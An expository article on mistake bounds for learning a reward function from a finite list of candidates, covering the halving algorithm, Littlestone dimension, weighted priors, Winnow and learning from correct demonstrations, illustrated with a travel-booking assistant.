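# Mistake bounds for learning a reward function from a set of candidates

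## The learning problem and what counts as a mistake

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses human feedback to work out what a person wants, and acts on it. What the person wants is usually represented by a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, higher for better actions. In the simplest version of the problem, the system (the learner) starts with a list of reward functions, one of which is right, and has to act well while it finds out which. Learning theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a good algorithm can keep the total number of errors to roughly the logarithm of the length of the list.

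Programmers can also try to write the reward function by hand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the usual process. The designer starts with a simple stand-in that seems to fit the user's goals, finds in testing that the system earns a high score by doing something the user never intended, adds a requirement, and tests again. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car with a reward for parallel parking, which may park successfully and still box in the neighbouring cars. Courtesy on the road is hard to spell out, but people can often recognise its absence or show what they would have done instead, and reward learning tries to use these judgements and demonstrations.

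### Tasks, actions and candidates

Suppose a woman lets a software assistant book her train journeys. The assistant has four candidate reward functions. The first favors cheaper trains, the second favors quicker trains, and the third favors trains with fewer changes. The fourth rates every train that leaves after eight in the morning as equally good and every earlier train as bad. The fourth matches her actual preferences. On Monday the timetable offers three trains.

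| Train | Leaves | Fare | Journey time | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.40 | £18 | 3 h 10 min | 1 |
| B | 9.15 | £31 | 3 h | 0 |
| C | 10.30 | £54 | 2 h 20 min | 1 |

The candidate set contains the reward functions that the learner considers possible. When the set is finite, N is its size, so here N is 4. The target is the reward function the person actually uses to judge the learner's actions. In each round, the learner receives a task (a journey and a timetable), acts (books a train), and then gets some kind of feedback, which it can use in all later rounds. A mistake is a round in which the learner's action is not acceptable under the target. Booking train A would be a mistake, but booking B or C would not.

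A set of four candidates is a toy example. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, have in mind something like every reward function that a given neural network can compute as its parameters vary. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 32 million settings. That set is finite but far too large to list, so a limit that grows with the logarithm of N is much more useful than one that grows with N.

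When rewards take many values, counting every action short of the best as a mistake would be harsh, so Amin and colleagues allow a tolerance. In their setting, each task has a known reward (get the car parked), which is added to the person's own reward (drive considerately), which is unknown and the same in every task. The learner proposes a complete plan of behaviour. If the plan's value falls short of the best plan's by less than a fixed tolerance, the person is satisfied; otherwise the round counts as a mistake.

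This requires the person to assess plans as well as demonstrate good ones. Amin and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that the person only has to answer yes or no, and that a flaw the person fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. The second argument suits the mathematics better than it suits safety, because a limit on how many times a system surprises its user does not limit the harm that the user overlooks.

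### Kinds of feedback

In the most generous arrangement, the assistant receives a correction after each error. If the assistant books train A, the woman objects and names B as a train she would have taken. The assistant can then rule out the first candidate, under which A was best, and the second, under which C was best. The other two are consistent candidates, meaning that they agree with all the feedback so far. If the woman doesn't object, the assistant learns that its action was acceptable. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a setting where the learner answers yes or no and then finds out whether it was right. A learner with two possible answers can infer the right one when told the other is wrong, but here there are three trains, so the woman has to name B as well as reject A.

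Now suppose that she never comments on the assistant's choices and only forwards the ticket she bought herself. The assistant proposed C, and she bought B. C was not a mistake, because it also leaves after eight, but the assistant cannot know this. If the target had been the candidate that favours fewer changes, she would have forwarded the same ticket and C would have been wrong. The learner receives a demonstration in every round, an action or answer shown to it as good, but never learns whether its own action was acceptable. Joshi and colleagues use this setting as a model of supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns from questions paired with good answers by experts. A mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in wording or approach, so a mismatch between the model's answer and the expert's is very weak evidence of error.

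A comparison gives even less information. When the woman is asked to choose between A and B, she picks B. Her choice rules out only the candidate that favours cheap trains. The candidate that favours quick trains also ranks B above A, because B is ten minutes quicker. A comparison doesn't show that either option is acceptable, since she could prefer one of two trains even if both leave before dawn.

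Comparisons are nevertheless the usual training data for a reward model, a trained network that estimates a reward function. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses them much as the train example does. The method keeps a space of possible reward models, collects people's preferences on cases where the remaining models disagree, and uses each batch of answers to remove part of the space. It guarantees a limit on the number of preferences that people have to supply, which is different from a limit on bad actions.

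In all these arrangements the learner needs an assumption about how the feedback arises from the target. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of a research programme on when reward learning methods can be trusted, explains that this is because reward functions are not directly observable in any kind of data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on human judgements, rests on the assumption that people's labels reflect the underlying reward function apart from random errors of a particular form. The train example used the simplest assumption, that the woman never errs.

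### Mistake bounds, sample complexity and identification

A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes on any sequence of tasks, whatever its order or length. Sample complexity is the number of randomly drawn examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Identification means finding the target reward function or one that leads to the same behaviour in every task.

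The exact definition of a mistake bound goes back to Littlestone. A mistake bound for a learning algorithm is any number at least as large as the most mistakes the algorithm can make, over all targets in the class and all sequences of tasks. The definition involves no probabilities or averages, and mistakes count from the first round because the learner has no separate practice period.

Sample complexity applies to a setting with two phases. In the version that Joshi and colleagues use, the learner first receives m tasks, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, each with a demonstration. Learning then stops. The sample complexity is the number of tasks m that suffices to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learner's average reward on fresh tasks from the same distribution is at most ε below the demonstrator's. If answers are simply right or wrong, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 mean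 that, with probability at least 99%, the learner's accuracy is at most five percentage points below the demonstrator's. Littlestone already pointed out that one can adapt an algorithm with a mistake bound to do well in a two-phase setting, and Joshi and colleagues derive their sample complexity this way.

An assistant can make few mistakes without identifying the correct reward function. After Monday's correction, two candidates are still consistent, one that favours fewer changes and one that forbids early starts. If the train with the fewest changes leaves after eight on every later timetable, the assistant can book that train for years without a mistake and never learn which candidate the woman has in mind. Whether this matters depends on what she asks for next.

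### What the definitions take for granted

Realizability is the assumption that the target is in the candidate set. Littlestone assumes that the function to be learned comes from a known class, and Amin and colleagues give their learner a set of possible rewards that contains the true one. If the woman's real concern is to avoid one particular station, none of the assistant's four candidates describes her, and no guarantee that depends on realizability applies.

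Joshi and colleagues assume only that the list of candidates contains the right standard of correctness. Much earlier work instead assumed that the demonstrator's way of choosing among good answers belongs to a known and limited class. For mathematics, that would require a model of how particular students write their solutions, while the assumption about the list doesn't restrict how they write. Joshi and colleagues show that their assumption is strictly weaker when the demonstrations are always correct. It is still a strong assumption, because the list must contain the exact standard.

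Littlestone also assumes that a single function is correct for the entire sequence. A reward learner needs the same assumption, which includes assuming that its own actions don't change what the person wants. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Bankers in the example get their rewards more easily, which gives the child a reason to ask the mother. Mistakes can't be meaningfully counted here because no reward function is correct until the child has acted.

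### Why the order of tasks matters

A guarantee based on sample complexity covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the training tasks. This condition often fails once a system is in use. If the woman changes jobs and starts to travel abroad, where there are night trains, a guarantee based on domestic journeys doesn't cover them. A mistake bound still holds after such a change because it doesn't assume a distribution. Littlestone lets an adversary choose the tasks and their order, and Amin and colleagues also allow the worst possible choice of tasks. Neither assumes that real tasks are chosen this way, but a bound that holds in the worst case also holds for any tasks that come up in practice.

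This protection lasts only while feedback continues. The learner handles night trains because the woman keeps correcting it when it books the wrong one. A system that stops learning at release is back in the two-phase setting, and a mistake bound does not limit its errors after that.

The bound also does not limit when the mistakes happen. As Littlestone noted, an adversary can repeat one familiar task any number of times before presenting something new. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example in which a learner must keep producing new valid strings from one of two infinite languages, without knowing which. The two languages have a finite number n of strings in common. The learner can produce these shared strings for the first n steps, but at step n + 1 it has to guess. It makes at most one mistake in total, but n can be arbitrarily large,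 so the mistake can come after a million correct steps.

A mistake bound counts all errors equally, however serious they are. One error in a million is excellent for ordinary purposes, but an assistant with one mistake left to make could make it on a trip to the seaside or on the way to a funeral, and the bound would be the same.

### Where the problem comes from

Littlestone's paper was about learning yes/no rules, not human preferences. The examples he had in mind have many features, most of them irrelevant, as happens in pattern recognition. Others had counted mistakes before him, and he credits essentially the same model to Barzdin and Freivald in 1972. He contrasted his model with the two-phase model that Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984.

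The other line of work, now known as inverse reinforcement learning, begins with Russell's 1998 paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which appeared at the annual conference on computational learning theory. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem and described the full set of reward functions, typically a large one, that would make an observed way of behaving optimal. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where an expert can demonstrate the right trade-offs more easily than write them down.

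AI safety researchers took up the idea of a learner that is uncertain about its own reward function. In *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong (2017) assumes that the reward function is unknown, "but there is a finite set of candidate reward functions". His learner assigns each candidate a probability that depends on everything it has done and observed, and aims for a high expected total reward. The post does not specify how the learner gets these probabilities, which could come from questions and answers or observation of human behaviour, for example, and it does not bound the learner's errors. When a reader asked how the set-up differed from an existing one, Armstrong replied that it added nothing and that all these formalisms were pretty similar.

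A few weeks earlier, Amin and colleagues had combined the two lines of research. They kept the unknown human reward of inverse reinforcement learning, let the tasks arrive in any order, and asked, as Littlestone had, how many mistakes the learner would make.

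## Eliminating candidates when every error is corrected

When the person corrects every error by naming the action she wanted, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates and, after each error, delete those that the correction contradicts. Littlestone called this the halving algorithm, and noted that forms of it had already appeared in the paper by Barzdin and Freivald and in later work by Mitchell and Angluin.

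### How the algorithm works

Assume for now that every candidate ranks exactly one action best in each task. The learner starts with the full list of N candidates and repeats these steps:

1. Receive a task and work out which action each remaining candidate ranks best.
2. Take the action that the largest number of candidates rank best. In a tie, any of the leading actions will do.
3. If the person accepts the action, keep the list as it is.
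4. If she names another action instead, delete every candidate that does not rank that action best.

The learner could also delete candidates after a correct choice, removing those that would have chosen something else. Littlestone's version does this, but he notes that his proof also works if the learner deletes candidates only after mistakes.

Suppose n candidates remain when the learner makes a mistake. Let a be the number of candidates that rank the learner's action best, and let b be the number that rank best the action the person then names. Only the second group survives the correction. The learner took the action that the most candidates ranked best, so b is at most a. The groups don't overlap, so a + b is at most n. Therefore b is at most n/2, and each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates.

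With two actions, an error means that the majority was wrong, so the correction eliminates at least half of the candidates. With more actions, the most popular one may have well under half of the votes, but the correction also eliminates the candidates that favoured any other wrong action. If ten candidates split 4, 3 and 3 among three actions and the action with four votes is wrong, three candidates remain.

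The target always ranks the named action best, so no correction deletes the target. After M mistakes, the list therefore contains at least one candidate and at most N/2ᴹ, so 2ᴹ is at most N and M is at most log₂ N. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) proves the two-action case in the same way.

A learner with a thousand candidates makes at most 9 mistakes, and one with a billion makes at most 29. Doubling the list adds one mistake to the bound. This is because log₂ N is the number of bits (yes/no answers) needed to pick out one candidate from N, and each mistake supplies at least one bit. But for some very long lists, even the logarithm is large. For the network with a million 32-bit parameters, the bound is 32 million mistakes, which is more than anyone will correct in a booking assistant.

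The correction has to name the right action. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013), which extends Littlestone's results to more than two answers, also considers a learner that is told only whether its answer was right. After an error, it can delete the candidates that agreed with its answer but cannot choose among the rest. If there are k actions and the learner picks the one recommended by the largest number of candidates, an error is guaranteed to remove only 1/k of the list. With a thousand candidates and twenty actions, this argument allows 134 mistakes instead of 9. A better algorithm may make fewer, but some loss is unavoidable. The paper cites a proof that the weaker feedback can multiply the best possible mistake bound by at most 4k log k, and that for some classes the factor grows about as fast as k.

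### Eight candidates and at most three mistakes

Suppose the woman from the train example also lets her assistant book hotel rooms. The assistant knows that she may care about privacy (her own bathroom), cost and noise, but it doesn't know which of these matter to her. Each can matter or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates, including the one in which none of them matters.

Each candidate includes certain concerns and gives a room one point for each of them that the room satisfies. It also subtracts a tiny amount for distance from the station, so the nearer of two rooms with equal points scores higher and there is always a single best room. The woman in fact cares about cost and noise and would happily share a bathroom.

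On each of her first three trips, the assistant has to choose between a room near the station and one farther away. The farther room has one advantage, and the two are otherwise alike. The votes are tied every time, and the assistant happens to break each tie the wrong way.

| Trip | Advantage of the farther room | Votes (nearer–farther) | Assistant books | She wanted | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
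| 1 | Own bathroom | 4–4 | Farther | Nearer | None; cost; noise; cost and noise |
| 2 | Lower price | 2–2 | Nearer | Farther | Cost; cost and noise |
| 3 | Quiet street | 1–1 | Nearer | Farther | Cost and noise |

After the third correction, only the target is left, so the assistant makes no more mistakes, whatever rooms it has to choose from. Since log₂ 8 = 3, the assistant can make at most three mistakes for any order of trips and any target among the eight.

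Three mistakes are possible only if every error leaves exactly half of the list. Suppose the first trip had instead offered three rooms: the nearest, with no advantages; a second with its own bathroom; and a third, the farthest away, that was cheap and quiet. The first room ranks highest under one candidate, the second under three, and the third under four, so the assistant books the third. That is right in this case, but it would be wrong for a woman who cared only about privacy, and her correction would leave three candidates. At most one more mistake could follow, because it would leave only one candidate.

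The learner's behaviour may not match any single candidate. If the list had contained only the three candidates with a single concern each, then on every trip in the table two of the three would have preferred the nearer room. The assistant would at first have booked like someone with none of the three concerns, and no candidate on that list describes such a person. Learning theorists call a learner "improper" if it can use rules from outside its class. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors*, point out that this freedom is very powerful, and that in some extreme cases only an improper learner can succeed.

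### Following a single consistent candidate

A simpler learner picks any consistent candidate and follows it until it makes a mistake. Each mistake eliminates at least that candidate, so the learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes. Hsu (2020, *Notes for COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017*) and Shalev-Shwartz both contrast this learner with the halving algorithm, whose bound is exponentially smaller.

The assistant can actually make all N − 1 mistakes. Suppose a city has a thousand hotels, and the woman will accept any of them except one where she once had a dreadful stay. There are then a thousand candidate reward functions, one for each hotel that might be the bad one. In each round, a colleague suggests a hotel, and the assistant accepts or declines.

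An assistant that follows one candidate at a time might begin by assuming that hotel 1 is the bad one. If the colleague suggests hotel 1, the assistant declines and the woman objects, which rules out only that candidate. The assistant then assumes that hotel 2 is the bad one, the colleague suggests hotel 2, and so on. If the bad hotel is the last on the list, the assistant makes 999 mistakes.

The halving algorithm makes one mistake. Any suggested hotel is acceptable under 999 of the thousand candidates, so the assistant accepts every suggestion until it books the bad hotel. The correction then leaves a single candidate.

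The comparison changes if we consider how much harm each mistake did. The first learner refused 999 good hotels but never sent the woman to the bad one, while the second made its only mistake by sending her there. If that stay would be a thousand times worse than a needless refusal, the second learner did slightly more harm despite its better mistake bound.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

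The hotel list has a thousand candidates, so the general bound is 9 mistakes, but one is enough to learn it. The size of a list is therefore only a rough measure of how hard it is to learn. Littlestone found an exact measure by considering an adversary who wants the learner to fail.

The adversary's plan is a tree. Each node above the leaves is a task with two branches, which are labeled with different answers. For the plan to work, every path from the root to a leaf must match some candidate, meaning that the candidate gives all the answers along that path. The adversary first presents the task at the root. Whatever the learner answers, at least one of the two branches has a different answer. The adversary declares that answer correct, follows the branch and presents the next task. In a complete tree of depth d, where every path has d branches, the learner makes d mistakes in a row, and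 all the adversary's statements are still true for some candidate.

The Littlestone dimension of a candidate set is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. The three hotel trips in the table form such a tree, with the bathroom at the root, the price on the second level and the street noise on the third. Its eight leaves correspond to the eight candidates. The set's dimension is therefore at least 3, so no deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) could guarantee fewer than three mistakes on it.

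The dimension is at most log₂ N. A complete tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves. Any two paths split at a task where they require different answers, so one candidate cannot match both. There must therefore be a different candidate for each leaf, which means 2ᵈ ≤ N and d ≤ log₂ N.

In the bad hotel example, the dimension is 1, however many hotels there are. Whichever hotel is at the root, only one candidate fits the "decline" branch, and one candidate cannot give two different answers to a further task. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the same example with infinitely many rules, each of which picks out one point on a line.

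Suppose instead that the woman accepts any room up to some maximum price, and there are a thousand possible maximums. An adversary can suggest a room priced in the middle of the remaining range, contradict the learner's prediction, and repeat with the half that is left. This forces 9 mistakes, the most the log₂ bound allows, compared with 1 for the previous list of the same length. Littlestone's paper includes an example with thresholds of this kind in which the best possible mistake bound is exactly log₂ N, so no smaller bound that depends only on N can hold for every list.

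Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. It works like the halving algorithm, except that it compares groups of candidates by their Littlestone dimension instead of their size, and takes the action whose group has the highest dimension. Suppose the remaining candidates have dimension d. Two different actions cannot both have groups of dimension d, because joining their trees under the current task would give a tree of depth d + 1. So if the learner is wrong, the surviving candidates have dimension at most d − 1. Since each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, the total number of mistakes is at most the initial dimension.

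In one of Littlestone's examples, which has nine yes/no rules, the halving algorithm and the optimal algorithm make different predictions. On a certain question, five of the rules answer no and four answer yes. Like the bad-hotel candidates, each of the five says yes to one question of its own, so the learner can find the correct rule among them with at most one mistake. The four give every combination of answers to two further questions, so an adversary can force two mistakes there. The halving algorithm predicts no because most of the rules do, and if the answer is yes, it can end up with three mistakes in all. The optimal algorithm predicts yes, so a mistake on this question leaves it with only the five, and it never makes more than two mistakes in total.

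For deterministic learners, then, the Littlestone dimension is the best possible mistake bound. Random choices can help, but *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* shows that an adversary can still force at least half that many mistakes on average. Researchers still use these trees for new problems, such as learning to check the step-by-step reasoning of language models (*Verify to Amplify*, 2026).

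### Unequal prior weights

The halving algorithm treats all candidates as equally plausible, but a designer often knows that some are more plausible than others. For instance, most travellers care about cost. The designer can use this knowledge by giving each candidate a positive weight, larger for more plausible candidates, with the weights adding up to 1. The learner then takes the action whose supporting candidates have the greatest total weight, and deletes candidates as before.

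The proof of the new bound tracks the total weight of the remaining candidates instead of their number. Hsu uses this method for a related algorithm that reduces a candidate's weight after an error instead of deleting the candidate. Here the total starts at 1. When the learner is wrong, the candidates that support the named action weigh no more than those that support the learner's action, so at most half of the weight survives. After M mistakes the total is at most 1/2ᴹ. The target is never deleted, so the total is also at least the target's weight p. Therefore 1/2ᴹ ≥ p, which gives M ≤ log₂(1/p).

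If all N candidates have weight 1/N, the bound is again log₂ N. Suppose instead that the designer gives half of the weight to the candidate with cost and noise, and divides the rest equally among the other seven. The assistant then makes at most one mistake if the favoured candidate is right. The others have a weight of 1/14 each, and log₂ 14 is about 3.8, so the bound for them is three mistakes, the same as with equal weights. In general a poor guess does raise the bound, but only moderately, since a target with a weight of one in a million still allows at most 19 mistakes. A weight of zero makes the bound infinite, which has the same effect as leaving the candidate off the list.

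The weights behave like a Bayesian learner's probabilities when feedback is never wrong. But the bound applies only if the learner takes the action most likely to be best, which is not always the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose candidates with nine tenths of the weight rank a non-refundable room slightly above a refundable one, while the rest rate the non-refundable room as far worse. A learner that maximises expected reward, like the one in Armstrong's post, books the refundable room. If the woman then says the non-refundable room was better, her correction removes only a tenth of the weight, so the halving argument fails. The cautious choice may still be sensible, and under a tolerance like that of Amin and colleagues, it might not even count as a mistake.

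### Assumptions of the proof

The log₂ N bound depends on the following assumptions:

- The target is on the list and stays the same throughout. Otherwise the corrections can delete every candidate and leave the learner with nothing to count.
- The corrections are right. A single wrong one can delete the target, and the algorithm has no step that brings it back.
- The person corrects every error and names the right action.
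- Every candidate has a unique best action in each task.
- The learner can work out that action for every candidate on the list.

The last assumption is easy to overlook because the proof only limits the number of mistakes, not the computing time. A computer can easily go through a thousand candidates before each booking, but no computer could go through every setting of even a small neural network. Littlestone set efficiency aside in his general results, then devoted most of his paper to Winnow, an algorithm that doesn't need a list of candidates for certain kinds of rule.

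Suppose the woman rejects a room if it has any of three particular defects, out of a thousand possible ones. There are about 166 million ways to choose the three. The halving algorithm would make at most 27 mistakes, but it would have to check 166 million candidates for every room. Winnow instead keeps one number for each possible defect, starting at 1. It rejects a room if the numbers for the defects present add up to more than 500. If it accepts a room that it should have rejected, it doubles the numbers for the defects present, and if it rejects a room that it should have accepted, it sets them to zero. Littlestone's bound for this version is 2k log₂ n + 2, where n is the number of possible defects and k is the number that matter. In this example, the bound is 61 mistakes, a little over twice the bound for the halving algorithm, but Winnow needs far less computation. It relies on the simple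 structure that these candidates share, so it doesn't work for an arbitrary list of reward functions.

The assumption of a unique best action is the easiest to relax, as long as the person still objects to every error. Let each candidate accept several actions, and let the learner take the one that the most candidates accept. If the woman rejects it and names an acceptable alternative, the remaining candidates are those that accept her action and reject the learner's. They cannot outnumber the candidates that accept the learner's action and reject hers, because at least as many candidates accept the learner's action as accept hers. Each correction therefore still eliminates at least half of the list, and the bound remains log₂ N. The argument requires both the rejection and the alternative. A demonstration alone would not rule out candidates that accept both actions, so the list might not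 shrink at all.

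## Learning from correct examples without being told of errors

Suppose the assistant also suggests a lunch from the canteen menu to the woman every morning. She never comments on the suggestions, but in the afternoon the assistant sees the receipt for the lunch she bought. As with the forwarded train tickets, it learns of one acceptable choice but isn't told whether its own suggestion was acceptable.

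Joshi and colleagues prove mistake bounds for this kind of feedback. In the basic version, every candidate accepts or rejects each answer, and the target accepts every demonstration. A mistake counts even if the learner never finds out about it. The bounds hold even if the demonstrator always picks the least helpful acceptable answer.

### Why majority voting breaks down

When the woman objected to an error and named an alternative, her objection removed every candidate that accepted the learner's answer, which was the largest group. A demonstration removes only the candidates that reject the demonstrated answer. Suppose ten candidates remain, of which nine accept the suggested dish and eight accept the dish she buys. If the suggestion was wrong, an objection would leave one candidate, while the receipt alone would leave eight.

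An assistant that keeps following the majority can therefore make mistakes for a long time. Suppose the woman cannot eat celery, but the assistant knows only that the ingredient she cannot eat is one of 100 on a list. Each candidate names one ingredient and accepts every dish without it. Every day the canteen offers one dish whose only listed ingredient is celery, and another that has no celery but contains two ingredients the assistant has not yet ruled out.

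On the first day, 99 candidates accept the celery dish and 98 accept the other, so the assistant suggests the celery dish. The woman buys the other one, which clears its two ingredients. On the second day the counts are 97 and 96, and the assistant suggests celery again. After 49 days, two candidates are left and the assistant has made 49 mistakes. If she had objected on the first day, the assistant would have made only one mistake, because only one candidate rejects the celery dish.

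Joshi and colleagues prove that majority voting makes at most N − 1 mistakes on a list of N candidates, and that for every d there is a list of 2d candidates on which it makes at least d − 1. The upper bound holds because every mistake eliminates at least one candidate and no demonstration can eliminate the target. If all the consistent candidates accept some answer, majority voting chooses such an answer, and the target accepts it too. Otherwise, at least one of them rejects the demonstration and is eliminated.

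A limit of N − 1 mistakes is of little use when there are many candidates. For a billion candidates, it allows almost a billion mistakes, while the halving algorithm with corrections makes at most 29.

### Doubling the weight of neglected candidates

Joshi and colleagues repair the rule by giving each candidate a weight, which starts at 1. In every round, the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight.
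2. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.
4. Leave the weight of every candidate that accepts both answers as it is.

The only difference from majority voting is the doubling, which the learner does in every round where some surviving candidate rejects its answer, without knowing whether the answer was wrong.

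The following example applies the rule to a shorter list of ten ingredients, with the same kind of menu. On the second day the two dishes tie, and the assistant happens to choose the wrong one.

| Day | Weight behind the celery dish | Weight behind the other dish | Assistant suggests | Weight of "celery" afterwards | Other candidates left, with weight 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Celery dish | 2 | 7 |
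| 2 | 7 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Celery dish | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Other dish | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Other dish | 4 | 1 |

The assistant makes two mistakes, while majority voting would have suggested celery on all four days. After the fourth day, the assistant can make no more mistakes as long as the menu always includes something the woman can eat, because any dish without celery has a weight of at least 4 supporting it and any dish with celery has at most 1.

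A surviving candidate's weight is 2 raised to the number of answers so far that would have been mistakes if that candidate were the target. A higher weight does not mean that the candidate is more likely to be the target. The first receipt fits all eight of the remaining candidates equally well, yet only the weight of "celery" goes up. Kleinberg and colleagues, who use the same rule, describe it as giving priority to the possibilities on which the learner has already made many mistakes.

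### Proof of the logarithmic bound

In each round, the demonstration and the learner's answer divide the candidates into four groups, with total weights a, b, c and d before the update.

| Candidates that accept | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learner's answer | a | 0 |
| Only the demonstration | b | 2b |
| Both | c | c |
| Neither | d | 0 |

The learner gave the answer with the most weight behind it, so a + c is at least b + c, and a is at least b. The total weight after the update is therefore 2b + c, which is at most a + b + c, and this is no more than the total before. The total starts at N, so it never exceeds N.

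The target accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero. When the learner makes a mistake, the target accepts only the demonstration, and its weight doubles; in all other rounds, its weight stays the same. After M mistakes, the target's weight is therefore 2ᴹ. This cannot exceed the total weight of all candidates, which is at most N, so 2ᴹ ≤ N and M ≤ log₂ N.

The halving algorithm has the same bound, but in its proof the total weight shrinks towards the target's weight, which stays at 1. In this proof, the target's weight grows while the total stays below N.

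The proof holds for every candidate that accepts all the demonstrations. If a thousand receipts leave five consistent candidates, the assistant has made at most log₂ N mistakes, judged by any of the five. The rule can therefore limit mistakes that the learner never sees, because the bound holds for every candidate that could still be the target.

The rule has the same practical weakness as the halving algorithm, since it needs a separate number for every candidate. It must also find the answer with the greatest total weight. This is easy when there are only two possible answers, but if the answer is an essay, the learner has to search through every possible essay. Joshi and colleagues hope for simplified versions that could run on real language models, but leave designing them as an open problem.

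### From a sequence of tasks to a random sample

Language models usually learn from a fixed collection of demonstrations before people use them on new questions. To get a guarantee for this two-phase setting, Joshi and colleagues run the weight rule once through m random examples and save a copy of the learner before each one. For each new question, the final system picks one of the m copies at random and gives its answer.

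For each copy, the next example was a fresh random task. The copies' average error rate therefore equals, in expectation, the number of mistakes in the run divided by m, which is at most (log₂ N)/m. With a thousand candidates, the run contains at most 9 mistakes, so the expected error rate after 180 demonstrations is at most 5%.

A guarantee that holds with high probability needs more. When every demonstration is correct, Joshi and colleagues show that a slightly gentler version of the rule has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most

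(16 log N + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

The number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε is thus of the order (log N + log(1/δ))/ε. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 5,000 demonstrations. For a billion candidates it gives about 11,400, so a list a million times as long needs a little over twice as many. The number of possible answers doesn't appear in the formula.

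No learner can improve on this bound in general, except in the constants. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that for every N there is a list of N candidates for which any learner needs a number of demonstrations of the same order, even if the demonstrator is always right. On some lists, majority voting needs far more demonstrations, a number proportional to N.

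Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a method Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007 can be adapted to this problem and also needs a number of demonstrations that grows with log N. However, it goes through the data many times, and its bound on the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At an error rate of 5%, 1/ε² is twenty times as large as 1/ε.

### Why imitating the demonstrator can fail

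Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a language model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. It models how the demonstrator behaves rather than which answers are acceptable. Joshi and colleagues show that this method can fail completely even with two candidates and a demonstrator who never errs.

In the first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A strict candidate accepts only 0, and a lenient candidate accepts both. The target is the strict candidate, so every demonstration is 0. No number of demonstrations can rule out the lenient candidate, because it also accepts 0.

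To apply maximum likelihood, we need a set of possible demonstrators. The natural choice is everyone whose answers are always acceptable under at least one candidate. That includes a person who answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question, since the lenient candidate accepts all these answers. This person would have produced the training data with certainty, so no one fits it better. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, a system that imitates this person is right at most 1% of the time. Because both candidates accept 0, the weight rule gives that answer from the start and never makes a mistake.

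The theorem shows only that some best-fitting demonstrator is terrible. A demonstrator who always answers 0 fits the data just as well, and a real training process may well prefer that simpler pattern.

But the second example has no ties. To keep the set of demonstrators small, it pairs each candidate with one demonstrator, who chooses uniformly at random among the answers that the candidate accepts. There is only one question. The first candidate accepts 100 answers and the second accepts 101, and only one answer is accepted by both. The target is the second candidate, and the real demonstrator always gives that shared answer.

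Each demonstration had probability 1/100 under the first candidate and 1/101 under the second. Maximum likelihood therefore always selects the first, and more data widens the gap. The selected demonstrator chooses at random among 100 answers, of which the target accepts one, so it is right 1% of the time. Repeating the answer in the training data or using the weight rule would have been right every time. The error comes from assuming that the demonstrator chooses evenly among acceptable answers, which favors candidates that accept fewer answers.

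Let k be the largest number of answers that any candidate accepts for a question. In this second version, after about (log N + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, the demonstrator fitted by maximum likelihood still gives at least one correct answer a probability of at least 1/k on all but a fraction ε of questions. This could be useful to someone who can check many attempts and keep a good one. For essays, though, the number of acceptable answers grows exponentially with length, so 1/k becomes too small for the guarantee to be useful.

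These examples show that a short list of reward functions is not enough to explain why supervised fine-tuning works when it does. Explaining this also requires an assumption about how people choose their answers or about how networks extend a pattern to new questions. The examples don't show that supervised fine-tuning fails in practice.

### Reward functions compared with demonstrators

The usual extra assumption is that the demonstrator comes from a short list of possible demonstrators. Joshi and colleagues show that if the list has K members and includes the real demonstrator, who is always right, then maximum likelihood has an error rate of at most 6 log(2K/δ)/m after m demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ.

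When the demonstrations are always correct, we can turn a list of demonstrators into a list of reward functions without making it longer. For each demonstrator, we create an artificial reward function that accepts exactly the answers that person might give. The woman's true reward function may not be among them, because she might also be happy with dishes she never buys. But every dish she might buy is acceptable to her, so an assistant that does well by her artificial reward function does at least as well by her true one. The weight rule can therefore run on the artificial list, with a guarantee that depends on log K.

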